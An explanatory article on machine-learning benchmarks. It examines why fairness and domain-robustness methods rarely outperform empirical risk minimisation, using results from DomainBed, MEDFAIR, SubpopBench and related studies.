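# Why fairness and robustness methods often fail to beat empirical risk minimisation in benchmarks

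## What is empirical risk minimisation, and what are the other methods meant to improve?

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the usual way to train a classifier, picks the model with the lowest average error on the training examples. Researchers have proposed many replacements for ERM and additions to it, meant to make classifiers fairer to social groups or more robust when the data change. In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected 341 publications on fairness methods alone, excluding those only on images or text. Whether such methods beat ERM depends a good deal on what one wants them to improve.

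HAM10000 is a public collection of about 10,000 magnified photographs of skin lesions, which researchers usually sort into benign and malignant. In *MEDFAIR*, a benchmark of fairness methods for medical images, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) used ERM to train a standard network on these photographs. They scored the network by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, so 100% is perfect and 50% is no better than guessing. Its AUC was 89.2% overall and 76.8% in the age group where it did worst.

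Similar gaps appear with real patients. Heinlein, Maron and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, tested a ready-made melanoma classifier on 1,571 suspicious lesions from seven German university hospitals. Its AUC was 97.4% for patients under 35 and 87.9% for those over 74. It correctly ruled out melanoma for 78% of the non-melanoma lesions in the younger group but only 57% in the older group. Fairness and robustness methods aim to reduce such gaps, though some of the gap may remain under any training method because lesions can be harder to tell apart in one group than in another.

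### Why average loss can hide a badly served group

Write $x_i$ for an image, $y_i$ for its label, $f_\theta$ for a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. With $n$ training examples, ERM chooses

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i).$$

The goal is to minimise the expected loss on future data. Empirical risk minimisation uses the average loss on the training data as an estimate of this expected loss, which is reasonable when future data come from the same distribution as the training data.

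Groups do not appear in the formula, but one can put them in. A group is a subset of examples that share an attribute, such as an age band, or that share both an attribute and a label. If group $g$ has $n_g$ examples and average loss $L_g(\theta)$, then the quantity that ERM minimises equals

$$\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,L_g(\theta).$$

ERM therefore weights each group in proportion to its size. Zong and colleagues report that patients aged 20 or under supply 2.4% of the HAM10000 images, so a model could get all of these images wrong and still be right on 97.6% of the collection. When improving the fit for a small group would make the fit for a large group even slightly worse, ERM tends to favour the large group.

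However, large neural networks can often fit every training example, including those from the small group. When they do, their errors on that group appear only on new images, because a network generalises worse from few examples than from many.

### Three different goals

Research on fairness and robustness has at least three goals, and a single paper often shifts between them. One is to make some rate equal across groups, such as the share of cancers a classifier misses. Another is to get the best possible result for whichever group fares worst. A third is to perform well on a new domain, meaning a source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital that supplied no training images.

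A method can help the worst-served group and still widen the gap between groups. For example, it might improve diagnosis for every patient but help the young most, when they were already the best served. Zong and colleagues suggest that the right goal depends on the use. Equality between groups matters in itself when people compete for something scarce, such as intensive care beds. For diagnosis, the researchers lean towards the best result for the worst-served group, because nobody gains from another patient's misdiagnosis. Performance at a new hospital is a separate goal and need not involve social groups.

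Each goal has its own measures. The table below gives invented results for a classifier that flags lesions as malignant.

| | Malignant, flagged | Malignant, missed | Benign, flagged | Benign, cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 72 | 8 | 36 | 684 | 800 |
| Older patients | 42 | 18 | 21 | 119 | 200 |

Overall accuracy is 917 out of 1,000, or 91.7%.

Demographic parity requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group. With $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction (1 means flagged) and $A$ for the attribute,

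$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b).$$

Here the classifier flags 108 of 800 younger patients (13.5%) and 63 of 200 older ones (31.5%), a gap of 18 points.

Equalised odds makes the same comparison separately among the truly malignant and the truly benign:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b) \quad \text{for } y = 0, 1.$$

The groups must have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The true positive rates are 72/80 = 90% and 42/60 = 70%. The false positive rates are 36/720 = 5% and 21/140 = 15%. The gaps are 20 and 10 points, and a common summary is their average, 15. Some benchmarks subtract this from 100 and report 85, so that higher is better.

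Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group:

$$\min_g P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid G=g).$$

The classifier is right for 94.5% of younger patients and 80.5% of older ones, so its worst-group accuracy is 80.5% if groups are defined by age alone. Defining them by both age and label gives four groups, and the lowest accuracy is 70%, for malignant lesions in older patients. Both definitions are common in the literature, so worst-group figures mean little unless the reader knows which one was used.

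The same table shows why parity measures need care. In these invented data, 10% of the younger patients' lesions and 30% of the older patients' are malignant, so a perfect classifier would have a demographic parity gap of 20 points, larger than that of the flawed classifier above. A classifier that clears everybody has no gap on either parity measure and is 86% accurate, but it misses all 140 cancers. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) use a similar trivial classifier to warn about levelling down, where groups become more equal because some or all of them do worse.

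### Distribution shift and the Waterbirds dataset

An in-distribution test uses data from the same distribution as the training data, usually because the researchers split one dataset at random. Distribution shift is any difference between the training and test distributions. The test data may come from a new domain or contain the same groups in different proportions. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls the second case subpopulation shift.

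A well-studied source of trouble is a spurious correlation: a link between an attribute and the label that holds in the training data but not where people use the model. The standard test case is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built for the purpose. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set they put 95% of each kind on its matching background, which gives these four groups:

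| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | about 180 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | about 1,060 |

A classifier that used only the background would get about 95% of the training images right. In the test set, each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so this classifier would score 50% overall and zero on waterbirds on land.

Yang and colleagues give a decomposition that shows where the shortcut enters. They treat an image as a set of core features $x_{\text{core}}$, here the bird itself, plus attributes $a$, here the background. Bayes' theorem then gives

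$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

The middle factor carries the spurious correlation. A rough illustration, ignoring the core features, is its value for a water background and the label "waterbird". In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have a water background, compared with 26% of all birds, so the factor is about 3.7. In the test set, both shares are 50%, so the factor is 1. A model that has learned the training value will predict "waterbird" too often when the background is water.

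The decomposition also separates other kinds of shift. Some attributes may be rare in training (attribute imbalance) or absent from it (attribute generalisation). Some labels may also be rare (class imbalance), which shows up in the last factor. Real datasets usually mix several of these shifts. Yang and colleagues list even Waterbirds under spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance.

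When Sagawa and colleagues report average accuracy on this dataset, they weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set. The background-only classifier would therefore score 95% on average, even on the balanced test set. They also balanced the validation set, which is used for tuning, in the same way as the test set. As they acknowledge, a validation set in practice would usually have the same skew as the training data, and tuning for the worst group would be harder and noisier.

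### Training, validation and test data

Most experiments divide the data into three parts: a training set to fit the model's parameters, a validation set to make choices that training does not settle, and a test set to compute the final score. Zong and colleagues split most of their two-dimensional image datasets 80/10/10.

Researchers use the validation set mainly to choose hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training starts, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the model, or the strength of a fairness penalty. They train the model under many settings, score each version on the validation set, and keep the best. They often choose when to stop training in the same way. This step is called model selection. Selecting for overall accuracy can give a quite different model from selecting for worst-group accuracy, even if every candidate was trained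 with plain ERM.

Tuning is also harder for unseen domains because, by assumption, nobody has validation data from the target. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes two valid ways to tune without it, either holding back part of every training domain for validation or holding back one whole training domain at a time. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard tuning on data from the test domain as an "oracle", not a valid way to compare methods.

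### The main families of methods

Hort and colleagues sort fairness methods by the stage at which they act. Of the publications they reviewed, 123 describe methods that change the training data, 212 describe methods that change the training procedure, and 56 describe methods that adjust the finished model. Some publications fall into more than one group. Robustness methods fit the same scheme fairly well, and many methods appear in both literatures.

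Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight, commonly one divided by its group's share of the data. With these weights, a waterbird on land in the Waterbirds dataset counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. Balancing gets a similar effect by drawing from every group equally often, or by discarding examples from the large groups.

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the worst group's loss, $\max_g L_g(\theta)$, instead of the average loss. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it when that group's loss is high, and scales the model updates by that weight. A network that fits every training example perfectly is optimal for both this objective and ERM.

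Invariance methods constrain a network's features, the numbers it computes from an image before a final classifier turns them into a label. In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict the group or domain from those features, while the first learns features that make this prediction fail. CORAL matches the mean and covariance of the features across domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same final classifier is optimal in every domain. All of these methods depend on assumptions about what stays the same between training and use.

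Parity penalties add a measure of inequality to the loss, giving

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \lambda \cdot \text{gap}(\theta),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of a gap. Rates such as the true positive rate jump as individual predictions flip, which gradient-based training cannot handle, so these methods use smooth approximations. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026) compares several such approximations of equalised odds with ERM on HAM10000.

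Post-processing changes a trained model's outputs without changing the model, for example by setting a separate decision threshold for each group. It takes little compute, but it can only use the scores the model already gives. In the invented table above, a lower threshold for older patients would catch more of their cancers but also raise more false alarms. Changing their threshold alone cannot make both rates match those of the younger patients.

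Augmentation makes the training data more varied. RandAugment applies random rotations, shifts and changes of brightness, while Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, sometimes deliberately pairing images from different groups or domains. Weight averaging takes the mean of the model's parameters over many points in training. It is meant to find a solution where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss, because many researchers expect such solutions to work better on new domains. SWAD, a well-known version, averages over every training step in a window chosen using the validation loss.

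Last-layer retraining keeps the features of an ERM model and refits only the final classifier on balanced data. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is the best-known form. The approach assumes that ERM has already learnt useful features and only combines them badly.

These families also differ in whether they need group or domain labels. Reweighting by group, Group DRO and parity penalties need the group of each training example, and invariance methods need its group or domain. RandAugment and weight averaging need neither.

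### What a multi-method benchmark holds constant

Someone who proposes a new method usually picks the datasets, groups, network and competing methods used to test it. This makes results from separate papers very hard to compare, even when they use the same dataset. On HAM10000, Zong and colleagues list five age bands, Tan and colleagues split patients in two at the age of 60, and *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* compares men with women. Sagawa and colleagues use CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, to test recognition of blond hair, while Tan and colleagues use it to test recognition of wavy hair. On Waterbirds, Tan and colleagues group images by background alone, so their worst-group accuracy averages over both kinds of bird, unlike the figure that Sagawa and colleagues report.

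Tuning varies just as much between papers. Zong and colleagues looked up the model selection rule in 17 earlier fairness papers and found that five stated none. Among the rest, some chose the model with the lowest validation loss, some chose the one with the best worst-group score, and one reported the best test result for each measure separately. A carefully tuned new method will often look better than an ERM baseline left at default settings, whatever the method's merits.

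A multi-method benchmark removes most of these differences. It runs every method on the same data splits and groups, usually with the same network and pretraining, and applies common measures. Every method, including ERM, gets a set number of attempts at finding good hyperparameters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed 20 random settings per method and test domain, then repeated the whole study three times with fresh settings, starting weights and data splits, so that the effect of a lucky search would show up as variation between repeats. Zong and colleagues also ranked the methods on each combination of dataset and attribute, and tested whether the differences in average rank were larger than chance would produce.

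Giving every method the same tuning budget may favour ERM somewhat. Zong and colleagues gave each method 20 tuning runs per dataset and attribute. For ERM, those runs searched only the learning rate, whereas one competing method had five settings to search. Twenty runs cover the possible values of one setting much more thoroughly than the possible combinations of five.

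## Do methods built for unseen domains beat ERM?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 58,000 models on their benchmark, DomainBed, and found that ERM did about as well on unseen domains as thirteen methods designed for them (ICLR 2021).

Later work has mostly confirmed this for methods that try to make features the same in every domain. But ERM as DomainBed ran it is no longer a strong baseline. When researchers start from networks pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images, the best methods beat it by more than ten points. Those methods mainly preserve what the network learned in pretraining, and better ways of training with ERM can do much the same.

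### DomainBed

The benchmark has seven datasets, each made up of several domains. The researchers hid one domain at a time, trained on the others, and measured accuracy on the hidden one.

| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | handwritten digits with three colour patterns | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | handwritten digits at six angles | 70,000 | 10 |
| PACS | art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
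| VLCS | four photo collections | 10,729 | 5 |
| OfficeHome | art, clip art, product pictures, real photos | 15,588 | 65 |
| Terra Incognita | wildlife cameras at four locations | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | six styles, from photos to quick drawings | 586,575 | 345 |

The experiments used a small network for the two MNIST datasets and ResNet-50, a standard image network, for the other five. ResNet-50 had already been trained on the ImageNet photo collection and was then fine-tuned (trained further) on the new data.

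They compared three rules for choosing among each method's 20 hyperparameter settings. Two are the valid rules described earlier: training-domain validation, which makes sense if the test domain resembles the training domains, and leave-one-domain-out validation. The third is the oracle rule, which they applied only to the final checkpoint of each run. They averaged every result over the three repeats of the study.

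ERM and six of the other methods had the following average accuracies, in per cent, over the seven datasets. SagNet randomises image style, and MMD is another method that matches features across domains. Group DRO here treats each domain as a group.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
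| SagNet | 67.2 | 63.6 | 68.7 |
| Mixup | 66.7 | 63.8 | 69.0 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| Group DRO | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
| MMD | 63.3 | 60.7 | 66.9 |

In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results, CORAL's average is 1.8 points above ERM's under leave-one-domain-out validation, which contradicts their statement that no method beats ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules. Much of that lead comes from Terra Incognita and Colored MNIST, where the scores are noisy. On OfficeHome, though, CORAL is at least two points ahead under all three rules, with standard errors of half a point or less. They report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant, but with three repetitions only a large or very steady gain would have been. They advise practitioners to use ERM or CORAL, which seems a fairer summary of their results than the one-point claim.

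The methods that look clearly worse than ERM lose mostly on one dataset, DomainNet. With training-domain validation, ERM scored 40.9% on it, IRM 33.9%, Group DRO 33.3% and MMD 23.4%. Without DomainNet, ERM would average 70.9%, IRM 70.6% and Group DRO 70.1%.

Near ties are not very surprising, because many of these methods contain ERM as a special case. If the strength of an invariance penalty is zero, what remains is ERM, so tuning can always retreat to it. A method can also change the loss without changing the solution. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, prove this for Mixup in a simple case, a linear model with an intercept and squared loss. Its average loss becomes

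$$R_{\text{Mixup}}(w) = (1-2c)\,R_{\text{ERM}}(w) + 2c\,(\bar y - w^\top \bar x)^2,$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the mean input and mean label, and $c$, between 0 and ½, depends on how the images are blended. The best ERM model's mean prediction equals the mean label. It therefore makes the last term zero while also minimising the first, so it is the best Mixup model too. The equivalence can fail for other losses and models, so it is at most a hint about why Mixup and ERM finished 0.1 points apart in DomainBed.

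ERM also averaged 81.9% on the four datasets that allowed a comparison with published results, slightly above the 81.6% average of the best published score for each dataset. The smaller networks used in some of the earlier papers explain only part of this result. RSC, a method that repeatedly discards the most active features, had a published PACS score of 87.8% with ResNet-50, but in DomainBed it scored 85.2%, just below ERM's 85.5%.

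### IRM on Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST ought to suit IRM, since the paper that introduced IRM also introduced this dataset, which is built around a spurious correlation. The task is to sort digits into two classes. The labels contain deliberate errors, so the class suggested by a digit's shape matches the label only 75% of the time. Each digit is also red or blue, and its colour matches the label in about 90% of the images in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third.

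When the third domain is the test domain, colour predicts the label correctly about 85% of the time in the two training domains, more often than shape does. ERM learns to rely on colour and scores 10.0% on the test domain, far worse than guessing. A model that ignored colour would score about 75%.

| Test domain: colour matches label in | ERM, training-domain validation | IRM, training-domain validation | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle |
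|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of images | 71.7 | 72.5 | 71.8 | 72.0 |
| 80% of images | 72.9 | 73.3 | 72.9 | 72.5 |
| 10% of images | 10.0 | 10.2 | 28.7 | 58.5 |
| Average | 51.5 | 52.0 | 57.8 | 67.7 |

With the oracle rule, IRM beats ERM by almost ten points, and nearly all of that gain comes from the third domain. Some IRM settings evidently steered the network away from colour. Training-domain validation cannot find these settings because, on its validation images, a model that uses colour gets about 85% and one that uses shape gets about 75%. Leaving out a training domain for validation does not solve this, since colour predicts the label there too. Under that rule, IRM scored 23.1% on the third domain, with a standard error of 10.7 points.

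One method, ARM, did gain noticeably on Colored MNIST under training-domain validation, averaging 56.2%. ARM gives the classifier a summary of the domain as an extra input. Its gain came from the test domain with 90% matching colours, where it scored 82.0%. Using shape alone cannot give much more than 75% accuracy, so ARM must have been using colour. It scored 10.2% on the third domain.

### Network size, and the authors' own caveats

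Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried ERM with a smaller network and found that moving from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 raised average accuracy by 3.7 points, more than any of the thirteen methods gained over ERM. That average includes the two MNIST datasets, where the network stayed the same. On the other five, the gain is about five points. Data augmentation added only 0.5 points, though the networks had already seen augmented images during pretraining. The researchers guessed that, among networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet largely determines accuracy on new domains.

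They cautioned that nobody can prove in general that no method beats ERM, because any such result holds only for particular datasets, networks and tuning choices. Stronger implementations of the competing methods might still win. They also questioned the datasets, since someone who wants to classify cartoons could simply label a few, and suggested more realistic tests, such as medical images from different hospitals.

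WILDS, a collection of datasets released in 2021, includes data of that more practical kind. The work on better ERM recipes, discussed below, uses two of its datasets, one of satellite images and one of tissue slides.

### Weight averaging and better ERM recipes

On DomainBed's five non-MNIST datasets, the next clear gains came from weight averaging. With ResNet-50, SWAD averages 66.9%, compared with 64.2% for ERM and 64.5% for CORAL, according to *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023). The CORAL scores come from DomainBed, where ERM averaged 63.3%, so a better ERM run alone cut CORAL's lead from 1.3 points to 0.3.

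ERM++ is a recipe that still minimises average loss but changes most of what surrounds it:

- Training continues until accuracy on held-back images from the training domains stops improving. The learning rate then drops tenfold, and this happens twice before training stops.
- A second run of the same length uses the held-back images for training as well.
- The network starts from better pretrained weights.
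- The new final layer trains alone for several hundred steps, so that its large early errors do not disturb the pretrained features.
- The final model is an average of the weights over the course of training.

With ResNet-50, ERM++ averaged 68.9% accuracy. Removing weight averaging lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, going back to the usual pretrained weights lowered it by 1.3, and not reusing the held-back images lowered it by 1.2. The remaining parts mattered less. Competing methods also improved ERM++ less than they improved ordinary ERM. MIRO, which keeps the network's features close to their pretrained values, added 1.7 points to ordinary ERM but only 0.5 to ERM++.

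ERM++ can be read either as ERM beating the methods built for unseen domains or as another method beating ERM. It still minimises the average loss, with no penalty that refers to domains, but most of its advantage comes from weight averaging, which others had proposed as an improvement on ERM. The usual baseline isn't entirely plain ERM either, because both DomainBed and ERM++ fill each training batch with equal numbers of images from every domain, which gives small domains extra weight.

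Teterwak and colleagues also tested DomainBed's guess about ImageNet accuracy and found little support for it. A version of ResNet-50 with 80.4% accuracy on ImageNet averaged 62.3% on new domains, while the standard version, with 76.1% on ImageNet, averaged 66.6%. The pretraining data did matter a great deal. With ViT-B, a transformer network, the same recipe averaged 65.3% with ImageNet pretraining, 76.9% with CLIP and 78.6% with DINOv2. CLIP learnt to match 400 million web images with their captions, and DINOv2 learnt from 142 million images without labels.

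Some of that improvement may come from test images appearing in the pretraining data. The researchers checked small samples from PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet, and found copies of 7.5% to 9% of the images in a large web collection of the type used for such pretraining. They found no copies of images from the two WILDS datasets, but the choice of pretraining still mattered there. Replacing ResNet-50 with DINOv2 raised accuracy from 48.1% to 54.8% on the satellite images and from 89.4% to 95.9% on the tissue slides. CLIP hardly helped on the satellite images, where its accuracy was 48.2%.

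Newer papers do not always use the stronger baseline. *ERM++* reports 50.8% on DomainNet with ResNet-50, yet *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) lists ERM at 44.0%. Even with that older figure, ERM scores higher than 17 other methods in the same table.

### Does the finding survive modern pretrained models?

Most recent work on new domains starts from CLIP or a similar model. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) reran a range of methods on the five non-MNIST datasets, starting from one such model. This model can classify images without fine-tuning by comparing how well an image fits captions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a horse".

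| Treatment of the pretrained model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 71.5 |
| ERM | 65.5 |
| CORAL | 65.0 |
| SWAD | 72.2 |
| Simple weight averaging | 73.6 |
| MIRO | 75.0 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning that includes the test domain | 86.8 |

Fine-tuning with ERM made the model six points worse on new domains than it was before fine-tuning. Matching features across domains with CORAL did not help. CLIPood did best among the single methods. It averages the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones and uses the pretrained text encoder in its loss. All the methods that clearly beat ERM here keep the network's weights near their starting values or average them.

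These methods also beat ERM on images that the model had matched poorly to their labels before fine-tuning, so their gains come from more than preserving answers that were already right. On these harder images, the CLIPood paper reports scores of 47.0% for ERM, 53.0% for simple weight averaging and 57.1% for CLIPood. A model that was also trained on the test domain reached 75.8%.

The weakness of this comparison is that the researchers ran each method with its recommended settings instead of giving every method an equal hyperparameter search. ERM fine-tuning of CLIP-like models seems to be very sensitive to such choices. In their runs, which updated the whole network, ERM scored 85.2% on PACS. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports 96.7% for ERM with a CLIP model of the same size, but trained only a linear classifier on fixed features. The two experiments used different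 CLIP weights, but that is unlikely to explain the 11.5-point gap. The paper's new method, which gives the classifier information about the domain, added only 0.1 points for this model.

Other recent papers report gains over ERM of varying size for methods they propose themselves. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) improves on one form of ERM fine-tuning by 1.1 points over three datasets, from 77.0% to 78.1%. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) reports a larger gain of 4.7 points over five datasets, where ERM scores 74.3%. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), fine-tuning methods for CLIP perform similarly on test data close to CLIP's pretraining data, but the paper's own method does better than the others on more distant data.

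Reruns give reason for caution about such figures. IB-ERM, which adds a penalty on the features to ERM, had a published score of 56.4% on Terra Incognita, ten points above DomainBed's ERM. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran both with ResNet-50 and got 50.3% for IB-ERM and 49.0% for ERM. On OfficeHome, IB-ERM scored 1.5 points below ERM. A different selection rule might explain part of the drop from IB-ERM's published score.

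DomainBed's finding about invariance penalties such as CORAL's still looks right for images, but it is no longer a good reason to fine-tune a whole pretrained network with default ERM settings. Someone starting from CLIP should at least compare the fine-tuned model with the original model, a linear classifier on fixed features, and weight averaging.

### Motion sensors, video and sound

The largest recent test on data other than images supports DomainBed's finding about training objectives. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin (2026) ran 410,400 experiments on recognising activities such as walking and climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. The test domain was either a new dataset or a new position of the phone on the body. They compared ERM with twelve other objectives on four networks, without web-scale pretraining. None was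 significantly better than ERM on average. ERM++ came closest on new datasets, with a gain of 0.8 points.

Changing the network itself helped more. A module called DDG, which adapts the network's filters to each input, added 1.4 points to ERM on new datasets. The best combination of objective, initialisation and module gained 2.9 points on new datasets and 4.9 on new positions. These last two gains are probably optimistic because the combination was chosen from 260 by test accuracy. In tests on images and on models of human preferences, Hanselle and colleagues also found that combinations of robustness techniques often beat the best single one, but that the best choice depended on the task, the measure and the validation data.

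The clearest exception to DomainBed's pattern comes from models that combine several signals. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained 7,402 networks on video with sound, on vibration and noise from motors, and on video with speech and text. It tried each method with its default settings and ten random ones, and used only the training domains for selection. The results look better than the marginal gains over ERM that the researchers describe, because three of the eight specialised methods beat ERM on all ten average accuracies when trained on several domains.

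MOOSA, which also trains the network to predict one signal from another, gained between 1.0 and 8.3 points over ERM. Its largest gain was in diagnosing motor faults, where it scored 78.2% against ERM's 69.9%. JAT, an adversarial invariance method, gained between 0.5 and 4.1 points. These methods may help partly because ERM relies too heavily on one of the signals, a problem that a single-image classifier does not have. Not all methods gained consistently. MBCD was about five points better than ERM at recognising kitchen activities from video and sound, but slightly worse at diagnosing motor faults.

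## Do methods built for rare groups beat ERM?

Methods built for rare groups beat ERM on some datasets, occasionally by more than 30 percentage points in worst-group accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from SubpopBench, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues presented at ICML 2023. They trained over 10,000 models to compare 20 algorithms, including ERM, on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records.

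Balancing the classes improves greatly on ERM when one class is rare. No method seems to beat ERM when the test data have attributes that never appear in training, although there is little evidence for this. If an attribute is rare but present in training, whether a method beats ERM seems to depend on whether the method is given information about which examples have the attribute.

### Four kinds of shift

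Each of the four kinds of subpopulation shift has at least one dataset that shows it fairly cleanly.

- Spurious correlation: in MetaShift, the task is to tell cats from dogs. The cats in the training photos tend to be indoors and the dogs outdoors.
- Attribute imbalance: in MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Only about 7% of the examples contain a negation.
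- Class imbalance: in MIMICNotes, a model reads the notes from a patient's first 48 hours in hospital and predicts whether the patient will die. About 10% do.
- Attributes absent from training: in ImageNetBG, models train on ordinary photographs and are then tested on objects pasted onto random backgrounds.

Yang and colleagues also measured how strong each shift is. For the link between an attribute $A$ and the label $Y$, they used normalised mutual information,

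$$\frac{2I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)},$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $I(A;Y)$ is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The result is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. Waterbirds scores 0.67, and no other dataset they could measure scores above 0.13. Gains on Waterbirds, the standard test case, may therefore not carry over to milder correlations.

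The class imbalance score is the entropy of the labels divided by its largest possible value, so a score of 1 means that all classes are equally common.

### Average results, with and without group labels

Group labels are often missing in practice, so the benchmark has three settings: no group labels, group labels for the validation data only, and group labels for both the training and validation data. Each algorithm is run with 16 random hyperparameter configurations, and the best one is rerun with three random seeds.

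When the groups are unknown, methods that need them treat each class as a group. Group DRO, for example, raises the weight of whichever class has the highest loss. LISA, which normally uses attributes to decide which examples to blend, becomes identical to Mixup. Three invariance methods (IRM, CORAL and MMD) are excluded, leaving 17 algorithms.

The table gives average worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets, in per cent, as Yang and colleagues report it.

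| Method | No group labels | Validation labels only | Training and validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.9 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| Group DRO | 64.5 | 65.6 | 69.6 |
| Reweighting | 63.6 | 65.1 | 70.8 |
| DFR | 66.2 | 67.2 | 67.8 |
| CRT | 66.1 | 65.8 | 70.4 |
| JTT | 60.1 | 62.6 | 64.2 |
| LfF | 52.9 | 54.1 | 55.0 |

Like DFR, CRT retrains the last layer, but it uses balanced batches of training data instead of validation data. The scores in the last column are somewhat inflated for every method, including ERM, because the researchers selected those models using test results.

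When group labels are unavailable, the methods that balance the classes gain between 3.7 and 6.3 points over ERM. Methods that use a model's errors to guess which examples are rare do much worse. JTT trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the first one's mistakes, and gains 0.2 points. CVaR DRO, which concentrates on the examples with the highest loss, scores 2.1 points below ERM. LfF trains a deliberately biased model alongside the real one, uses it to weight the real model's training examples, and scores 7 points below ERM. High loss is an unreliable guide to group membership because the examples may just be hard or mislabelled.

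These averages contain an error, because the summary figures for three datasets (MIMICNotes, CXRMultisite and Living17) do not match the paper's detailed results. For example, ERM's worst-group accuracy on MIMICNotes is 80.4% in the summary but 24.2% in the detailed results. The higher figure cannot be right for that model, because a model with at least 80.4% accuracy in every group would also have at least 80.4% accuracy in each class, and this one averages only 62.4% over the two classes. Leaving out the three datasets changes the averages without group labels to 62.3% for ERM, 66.6% for Group DRO, 69.7% for DFR and 52.7% for LfF. The broad pattern stays the same, and DFR's lead grows slightly.

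### Where DFR's gain comes from

DFR's average gain comes from a few datasets. The table below uses the detailed results for the three problem datasets, and all accuracies are without group labels.

| Dataset | Shifts present | Class balance (1 = equal) | ERM | DFR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMICNotes | class | 0.45 | 24.2 | 67.3 | +43.1 |
| CheXpert | attribute, class | 0.47 | 41.7 | 75.8 | +34.1 |
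| Waterbirds | spurious, attribute, class | 0.78 | 69.1 | 89.0 | +19.9 |
| CelebA | spurious, class | 0.61 | 57.6 | 73.7 | +16.1 |
| NICO++ | attribute, class, unseen | 0.98 | 35.0 | 38.0 | +3.0 |
| CivilComments | attribute, class | 0.67 | 63.2 | 64.4 | +1.2 |
| CXRMultisite | spurious, attribute, class | 0.12 | 0.0 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| Living17 | unseen | 1.00 | 5.7 | 6.0 | +0.3 |
| MetaShift | spurious | 0.99 | 82.1 | 81.4 | −0.7 |
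| MIMIC-CXR | attribute | 0.97 | 68.6 | 67.1 | −1.5 |
| ImageNetBG | unseen | 1.00 | 76.8 | 74.4 | −2.4 |
| MultiNLI | attribute | 0.99 | 66.4 | 63.8 | −2.6 |

DFR's gain over ERM comes entirely from four datasets. On the other eight, DFR averages 0.3 points below ERM. In the published summary, CXRMultisite replaces MIMICNotes among the four, with a gain of 10.7 points, and DFR averages 0.6 points below ERM on the remaining eight.

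Yang and colleagues conclude that current methods help with spurious correlations and class imbalance, but some of the apparent help with spurious correlations is probably a correction for class imbalance. All four datasets with large gains have unequal classes. DFR does not help on MetaShift, where the correlation is about as strong as in CelebA but the classes are nearly equal. In CelebA, the smallest group is blond men, who belong to the rarer class, so giving more weight to that class also helps the group.

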